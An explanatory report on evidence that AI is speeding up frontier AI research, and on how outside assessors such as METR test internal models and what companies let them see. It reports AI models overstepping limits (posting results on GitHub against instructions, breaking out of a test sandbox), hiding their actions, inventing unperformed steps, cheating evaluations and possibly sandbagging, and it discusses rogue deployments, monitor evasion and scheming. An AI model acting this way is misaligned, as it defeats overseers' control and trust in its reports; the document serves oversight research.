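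Until autumn 2026, the measurements gave the sceptics a reasonable case. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he was right, OpenAI could announce its research intern while its models got no better at the work its researchers needed. Anthropic didn't claim a doubling of progress either. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's documentation for two new models gave estimated speed-ups of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A doubling would have mattered because the company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's August risk report also treated its mid-July models as below its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"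 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

On the same day in November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which is the strongest evidence so far for the other side. As thezvi quotes it, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason.

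METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty, and thinks other causes were important in late 2025, so AI may have less than doubled the speed of research. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, Anthropic would have reached a pace of nearly 1.5 without AI. Research acceleration is then 2/1.5, or about 1.3. If AI accounts for the whole increase, it is 2. METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with anything from 1.3 to 2, before allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate itself. Even 1.3 would be substantial for a company that had less than 1 per cent of its work at AL4 in February, but it is far below the eightfold rise in code.

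OpenAI has since proposed a measure of the pace of progress that other companies could also use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that developers report how well their models predict text they haven't seen. This measure, log-perplexity, is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's latest models score below 0.8. A regulator could follow this figure for years without it becoming uninformative the way benchmarks do.

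Perplexity has a large gap as a measure of progress because it covers only pretraining. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Anyone who relied on perplexity would have thought OpenAI was making almost no progress while it learned to train reasoning models. The scores also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and what data it uses, which makes it hard to compare companies. A fall in perplexity, like a rise in benchmark scores, doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research.

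The recent figures explain part of the disagreement at Anthropic. METR's 1.9 is higher than the company's earlier 1.7 because it includes newer internal models. thezvi writes that, with only the released models, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and that its rate otherwise didn't change. The argument that progress has sped up for good depends on models that the public can't use.

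## Testing models that are used only inside the company

Most tests of AI models still take place around their release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the current standard as assessing a single model when it is publicly deployed. By then the developer's staff may have used the model for months, often with access to code and computers that no customer would get. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already asked developers to forecast their next models' capabilities and, at the very least, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

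### From training to release

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training, and staff may use an early snapshot while the company is still improving the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives enough dates to trace this period for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| Before 24 February | Early results in training point to very strong capabilities, and Anthropic holds the model back for a 24-hour review |
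| 24 February | Staff get the first early version |
| Until April | Staff use the model, a few dozen significant incidents occur, and Anthropic changes the training several times |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected partners access for cyber defence |

Staff had the model for six weeks before the announcement. In the incidents, it took reckless shortcuts to finish tasks and sometimes tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was using unacceptable means to try to do what users had asked, and had no hidden goal of its own. But the company admits it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

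Nearly all the incidents, including all of the worst ones, involved early versions of the model. Most results in the system card come from the final version, which Anthropic had retrained with those incidents in mind. Even an excellent test at release would therefore have missed the uncorrected version that was working on Anthropic's systems in March.

Six weeks isn't especially long for a trained model to remain unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three Anthropic models that were still unreleased on 5 November 2026. One had finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. Staff were already using such models, and those with access to the most capable one estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are bad at judging their own productivity,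 but the answers at least show that the model was in serious use.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that it built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests hadn't captured. Earlier models stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI once told it to post some results only on the company's Slack, but it got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and several later records in a public contest built on it.

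OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The replay used a small set of known failures, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI restored limited access some weeks before it published its account on 20 July.

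No law required the pause. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour. During those two months, an overseer who relied on published information would have known about the mathematics but not the incident.

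Even testing a model before internal use may be too late. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) treats this as evidence that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and called for stronger safeguards at all stages of training.

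### A proposal for governing internal deployment

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues proposed rules for this period in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a year before any of these incidents. Their proposal covers only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, and they acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use such systems.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a short summary by Apollo Research, which published the proposal, explains why a model may be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. The internal version may have weaker safeguards and permission to change code and run commands on the company's systems. The company may also use it for AI research, and its users may include other AI systems.

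Stix and colleagues focus on two risks. One is that people lose control of a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If the company unknowingly uses such a model to automate its research, the model could interfere with training, make hidden copies of itself and gain access to more and more of the company's systems. Each generation of models would help build the next, and people would find the process increasingly hard to follow.

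The other risk is a concentration of power, which could happen even if every model did exactly what its users wanted. A company with rapidly improving AI researchers could gain enormous economic and political power without outsiders noticing. A small group inside the company, or even one person, might then use the models to overthrow a government.

Testing a model helps much more with the risk that it schemes than with the risk that the people who run the company misuse it. A test might reveal scheming, but a perfectly obedient model would pass the same test and still follow harmful instructions from the company's leaders. The risk of misuse depends on who may use the model, for what purposes, and whether anyone outside the company knows.

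Other industries already control dangerous things before they reach the market. Stix and colleagues look at nuclear research, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices, but they focus on biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides. They chose these because they most resemble AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. In these fields, they often found rules that require developers to assess and reduce risks, share safety-critical information with selected people, and limit who may handle the material and how.

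The comparison with toxin laboratories is useful but imperfect, because an assessment before internal use has to rely on much less knowledge. A laboratory that orders a known toxin can look up its effects before it arrives. As Apollo Research itself observes, a developer often finds out what a new model can do by letting staff use it.

The proposal has five layers, in the hope that each will stop some of what the others let through:

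- Companies would extend their safety policies to internal use, with tests for scheming and measures to control it before staff get the model.
- Written rules would determine who may use the model and under what conditions, with more access for those who need it.
- A technical team would monitor internal use, and a separate board would supervise decisions about it.
- The company would share a description of the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards with relevant government agencies and cleared staff before internal deployment.
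- Companies and governments would prepare joint emergency plans in case everything else failed.

Stix and colleagues address all this to the companies, but suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in exchange for information. Some laws now require reports on internal use, and IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a common standard for these reports. A company board could stop a careless research team but would be less likely to stop the chief executive who appointed it, so preventing a concentration of power seems to depend more on the fourth layer than the third.

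The 2026 incidents support the case for controls on internal use, but not the specific fear of scheming. Anthropic and OpenAI both described models that went too far in pursuing an assigned task. That is less frightening than a secret plan, but it doesn't reduce the damage a model can do when it has access to important systems.

### When to test

A developer or an overseer could test before internal use, at fixed intervals, or whenever capabilities jump.

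Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is the best-documented example of testing a model before internal use. The company kept the model out of its agentic tools and gave only a small group access. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) then ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They used an automated auditor to probe the model's behaviour, checked for sandbagging, and ran the model on a week's worth of real coding prompts from staff. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model).

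Anthropic found no sign of coherent hidden goals and lifted the block. Testers saw some early warnings, including the model's tendency to invent steps it hadn't carried out. But they missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic attributes this to the short testing period, the small number of testers and the difficulty of imitating very long sessions. It still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

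Arithmetic also worked against the review. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of a model's completions (its separate pieces of output), the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent completions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a fraction p of completions, testers need to sample about 3/p completions. In early versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. If the rates were exactly those figures, testers would need about 30,000 completions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the first behaviour and 1.5 million for the second. They would also have to recognise the behaviour, and the completions would have to come from the sort of work in which it occurs.

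Hundreds of employees using a model every day easily produce that volume. Internal use is therefore partly a test, which is a good reason to start with few users, close monitoring and a way to withdraw the model. OpenAI drew much the same lesson from its pause.

Tests at fixed intervals can cover everything the company is using at the time, along with its monitoring and recent incidents. They also avoid the pressure of a launch, when a late test result can hold up a product. But a model can come into use just after an assessment. For example, the most capable model discussed in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, and staff got access to the much more capable Mythos Preview that same month.

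If an assessor takes a snapshot of the company every T days, starting on a random date, the chance of catching a model that is in unannounced internal use for L days is L/T, up to 100 per cent. For Mythos Preview, L was 42 days. For the Anthropic model whose training ended in July, L had reached at least 97 days by 5 November, if staff began using the model as soon as training ended.

| Time between assessments | Chance of catching a model used for 42 days | Chance of catching a model used for 97 days |
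| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 12% | 27% |
| Six months | 23% | 53% |
| Three months | 46% | 100% |
| Six weeks | 100% | 100% |

An assessment that lasts several weeks is somewhat more likely to overlap with the period when only the company has a given model. Even so, yearly visits would miss most models during that period, although assessors could still examine the records those models left.

The third schedule saves effort by testing only when something has changed. Anthropic already does this to some extent. Signs of unusual capability during training prompted the 24-hour review, and Anthropic's safety policy requires a new discussion of risk when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. At present, the developer decides what counts as significant.

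It also matters which earlier model the company compares a new one with. Suppose a test is due after a 20 per cent improvement on some measure, and each new snapshot is 15 per cent better than the one before. If the company compares each snapshot with its predecessor, it never has to test, even though the model is twice as good after five snapshots. Comparing each snapshot with the last tested model avoids this. But a rule based on capability alone still wouldn't require a test when the company gives the same model more freedom, for example by letting it run for days or approve its own actions.

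I̶n practice the schedules fit together fairly well.

A short check before a model is used internally can catch obvious problems, and a jump in capability can trigger a longer check. Regular outside assessments can catch problems the company missed or did not want to look for.

### METR's assessment of four companies

The first serious attempt at a regular outside assessment was a pilot by METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. The assessment is entity-based, meaning that it looks at each company's activity as a whole instead of at one model. METR designed it to be repeated on a schedule that doesn't depend on releases.

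After METR negotiated an agreement with each company, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the unedited text a model writes as it reasons before answering. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which is more than 300 pages long according to Neal & Leroy, METR's law firm. The companies saw a draft a week before publication. They could comment, and METR made minor edits, but the companies had no right to approve the report. Under some earlier arrangements, they could review and approve what METR published.

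METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and its progress report describes the evidence for each.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. In one benchmark, agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents could complete software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

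METR assessed motive mainly from incidents, some public and some reported privately by the companies, and from cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

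METR examined the companies' safeguards to assess opportunity. The most capable models still needed to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The monitoring systems had caught many real cases of bad behaviour, but they varied in quality and had weaknesses. METR learned about some of these weaknesses from a researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitors from inside the company.

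METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale if the company actively investigated, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

A rogue deployment needs means, motive and opportunity, so an assessor can rule it out by showing that any of the three is missing. In early 2026, the reassuring part of METR's conclusion depended heavily on the models lacking the means. As models improve, assessors will have to rely more on showing that motive or opportunity is missing. METR's evidence on both was mixed even for the March models, and both are harder to measure than whether an agent can finish a software project.

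The companies' cooperation came on generous terms. METR says openly that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability":

- Any company could leave without METR announcing it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
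- METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions and states that, apart from the cases it marked, no redacted information was important to them. That is a reasonable assurance, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. Silent exit is harder to correct for, because outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company began the process and left, and the companies with the worst results would have had the strongest reason to leave. The report is therefore better evidence about its four participants than about the industry.

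### What limits the tests

A test can reveal only the capabilities that testers manage to draw out of the model, a process called elicitation that takes time, tools and many attempts. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for help with biological weapons, it used a version without the usual safeguards, supplied search and research tools, revised its prompts after failures, and reported the highest score from any snapshot.

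Outside testers seldom get such conditions. Some told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, and larger tests are becoming too expensive to run. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. A tester limited to five attempts has a 59 per cent chance of seeing no success, and might then honestly report that the model can't do the task. With fifty attempts, that chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

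Sandbagging deliberately produces the same error, a score that understates what the model can do. A developer that wants a low score can supply a weaker version of the model or put little effort into the test. A model might also hold back on its own. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no case of this in Mythos Preview, which is mildly reassuring, but monitoring would also find nothing if a model were very good at holding back.

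Cheating can distort scores in the opposite direction. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites METR's finding that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly used hidden information to get through difficult evaluations. A score obtained that way doesn't measure the intended skill, although the cheating is useful evidence about how the model behaves.

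Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Given its other evidence, Anthropic thinks this rate is low enough for the results to remain informative.

Whether that's right depends on which transcripts make up the 29 per cent. If suspicion is spread evenly and a suspicious model always behaves well, the tests would miss 29 per cent of the misbehaviour they would otherwise find, which is tolerable. But dramatic scenarios, such as a chance to steal the model's weights, are the most likely to look staged. If the model suspects a test in nearly all of those, its good behaviour in them reveals very little, even if the average is still 29 per cent. Researchers can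 suppress the model's internal signs of suspicion and rerun the test, as Anthropic did in its 24-hour review, but this requires access to the model's internals.

A simpler problem with measuring time horizons is the shortage of long tasks. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the announcement, and estimated its 50 per cent time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a skilled person 16 hours or longer.

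With five tasks, one more success raises the score by 20 percentage points. If a model's true success rate is 50 per cent, the standard error, a measure of chance variation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22

so a model that deserves 50 per cent could easily score 20 or 80. METR says that the suite could still identify a model much more capable than the best publicly known ones, but that precise comparisons in this range aren't reliable. It is working on longer tasks. Until it has them, a rule that requires a new assessment after, say, a 50 per cent rise in time horizon would be unworkable for the most capable models.

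Short tasks also miss behaviour that takes hours to develop. OpenAI's old tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, and Anthropic's automated auditor struggled to imitate long sessions on real networks. Longer tests help, but each run uses more resources, so testers can do fewer runs and are more likely to miss rare behaviour. This is a strong reason to supplement the tests with incident records from real internal use, as METR did.

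### The second round

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but had not published one as of 23 November. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises, the pilot and one from August to October. The later exercise, METR's study of research acceleration, covered only Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

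A shortage of researchers seems to limit METR's work more than a lack of money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers. The Anthropic exercise alone took about 11 weeks. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report, and one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. METR has published no comparable work on the internal models of Google or Meta since the pilot, although it had expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

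## What outside assessors are allowed to see

METR could study research acceleration at Anthropic only because the company agreed to open its records. An outside assessor's access can range from reading published reports to working in the company's office. More access lets assessors answer more questions but also exposes more of the developer's secrets. Developers currently decide how much access to give.

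### Levels of access

| Access | What it can settle | What stays open | What it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public documents | Whether the company's argument holds together | Whether the company left anything out | Only what the company chose to publish |
| Answers to a questionnaire | Particular facts about how the company trained or tested a model | Whether the answers are true | Little, since the company words the answers |
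| Model access | What the model can do and how it behaves in tests | How staff use it, and how fast research is moving | The model's abilities and, if assessors see it, its reasoning |
| Employee-level access to systems | How staff use and monitor models, and whether safeguards work | Whatever nobody wrote down | Incidents, weak points in safeguards, research methods |
| A place inside the company | Whether daily practice matches the records | Whatever the company also keeps from its own staff | Plans, internal disputes, the work of individuals |
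| Compute records | How much compute goes to training, experiments and AI agents | What the company learned from it | The size and priorities of the research programme |

A reader with no special access can still find bad reasoning in a published report. METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the published argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before doing all of it. The August report had a problem that outsiders couldn't have found. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which also read a private version and other internal data, found that the public report "overall understates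 the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Companies also choose whether and when to publish. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published anything about the model's safety tests, and that OpenAI issued no system card, its usual safety document, for GPT-4.1.

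A questionnaire can cover facts that no test would reveal, such as whether the model under test is the one that staff use. METR tried one, an "assurance checklist", with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. METR still had to trust the answers, but written answers put the company's claims on record, so a later investigation could show if they were false.

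In the same evaluation, METR had access to GPT-5 and its reasoning. It used AI to review that reasoning, caught the model cheating many times, and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Companies have a commercial reason to guard this reasoning, because a rival could train a smaller model on it. Model access reveals very little about the pace of research. A test score, like a training-compute figure, doesn't depend on what the company does with the model.

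An assessor needs access to a company's systems to examine the safeguards around a model. The outside test of OpenAI's monitoring relied on such access and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. This work is useful, but nobody should publish it in full, because a list of ways to evade the monitor would also help an attacker, or a model that read it.

Evaluators who work in the developer's office can also talk with its researchers. They can ask why a chart stops in June, or hear that a team has quietly stopped following a procedure.

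An inspector could get compute records from a data-centre owner without entering the developer's offices. The inspector could use them to determine whether a company is making faster progress simply by using more chips, but not whether AI or people had the ideas. METR evidently saw a potential use for both kinds of information, since in 2025 it advised the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research, and to prepare for the possibility of requiring reports of training runs above a certain size.

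### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its report of 5 November 2026, METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October.

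METR called its access to internal data unprecedented. Anthropic redacted the detailed list of what it had supplied, but thezvi quotes a summary that METR could publish. It includes:

- scores of unreleased models on internal benchmarks, with sample tasks and what the agents spent on them;
- past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, data, inference and the use of chips;
- training compute in many areas, and spending on AI agents over time;
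- headcount, and which employees had contributed to which advances;
- lines of code and code changes, for the whole company and for some research teams;
- surveys of how much AI helped each team, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided the most sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers also spent a good deal of time collecting data, analysing it and commenting on METR's work. METR believes the two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration. Their help probably saved METR weeks, but it also meant that employees of the company being assessed gathered and partly analysed the evidence.

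METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Research tends to yield less for the same effort as the easy discoveries run out, and progress depends on growth in compute, so a large speed-up should require a large increase in something else. After seeing the evidence, most of the staff on the project estimated that the pace had roughly doubled for well-specified tasks, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times still plausible. Scripps News reports that they disagreed on some points, and they were less sure what the acceleration meant for broader or vaguer tasks.

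The main public evidence for the doubling is the combined benchmark index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A ratio like this depends heavily on where the old period ends. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives Anthropic's own estimates from the time of Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026. If the change in pace came with Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it came with the later Claude Opus 4.6, growth went from 15.7 to 67.4 points, a ratio of 4.28. The larger ratio deserves less weight because only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview.

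The ratio also depends on the earlier pace. METR thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15.5, the same 28.8 points would be only 1.4 times as fast.

METR lists other reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again very recently, further automation could add to the pace, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

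Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR considers this figure very uncertain too, but it helps narrow down how much AI has sped up the research. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI has sped up research by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the new pace is really 1.3 times the old one, the factor is about 1.2, and if it is 3 times, about 2.1.

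Users of the most capable internal model reported a twelvefold productivity gain, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. But the figure came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, Infobae reports. People answered the polls with little thought, and employees feeling 12 times faster doesn't mean the company moves 12 times faster. Staff also told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that this would change soon.

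METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The report's result can't be compared directly with that threshold, because the policy measures progress against the pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. An outsider would need Anthropic's older figures to convert between the two baselines.

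### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could have any non-public information redacted before publication. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. thezvi calls this disclosure METR's only recourse.

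Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the opening of METR's report, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, and KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and it says that this table and the notes in the text account for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

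Readers therefore know roughly what is missing from the report, but can't check much of what is in it. They can use public benchmark scores to partly test whether Anthropic's released models have improved faster. Those scores don't show how well the unreleased models perform, what caused the improvement or whether a bottleneck is near. METR admits that the report doesn't make its evidence transparent, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should on questions this serious.

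thezvi reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. This is plausible, since something persuaded a team that had expected little acceleration. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it all together. The full report might strengthen the case for a doubling, or it might give other experts good reasons to dispute it.

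Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could also show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

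The roadmap argument is strong for a training method that a rival could copy. It is weaker for an estimate of how much AI has sped up the research, because a rival would learn very little from it about how to do the same. Many facts fall between the two. For example, if Anthropic revealed that some approach had stopped producing results, competitors could save a lot of money by not trying it. The public can't tell how Anthropic decided what to withhold, because a redaction looks the same whether it covers a commercial secret or a dangerous one.

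Earlier reviews went more smoothly. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. METR (2026) again received an unredacted text when it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. An argument that a model is unlikely to sabotage anything can leave out much of the detail that competitors want, but an assessment of research speed has to cover the methods, compute and results that make the company competitive. Secrecy is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle to research monitoring than to most safety testing.

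A company can also leave evidence out of its report from the start, and then the right to challenge redactions doesn't help much. Anthropic's February report on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

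### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September 2026 essay that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised something similar.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic was encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. McCandlish says the study of research acceleration began well before this arrangement and is separate from it.

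| | Study of research acceleration | Embedded team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The pace of research and its causes | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Access | Data that Anthropic supplied, and about 15 interviews | Internal systems, an office and everyday contact with staff |
| What Anthropic may redact | Anything non-public | Narrowly defined categories |
| What METR may do about it | Disclose that redactions occurred and whether findings depend on them | Also dispute them in public, without revealing the content |

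CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the categories that Anthropic may redact. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says the team has no access to any of the three. In either case, how much the team can publish depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture". If the word covers only the design of the network, the team could publish much of the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from the November report, such as how quickly training is becoming more efficient. If it also covers training methods, the new terms might have changed little in that report.

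Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside assessors. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, also has access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also arranging work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

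The October announcement followed hard bargaining. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Other companies have made less specific promises. UA.News mentions OpenAI's pledge but names no evaluator there and gives no terms. The three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring is the closest thing to a placement there that METR has announced. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluations, which a company could probably satisfy by hiring an auditor for a few weeks. None of the news reports on METR's placement describes anything comparable at those four companies, though they may have private arrangements.

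METR had published its own proposal the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication of assessments and openness about limits on access and redactions. An employee is more likely to be frank in a private interview, and prompt publication matters because a developer may replace its best model within weeks. On its page about how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, METR divides the work into three questions:

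- What do a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models' behaviour, and might training be suppressing the evidence of something worse?
- Could internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- How much is automation speeding up the growth of capabilities?

Outside assessors couldn't answer any of these questions with model access alone, because the answers depend on incident records, the monitoring system and data on past progress.

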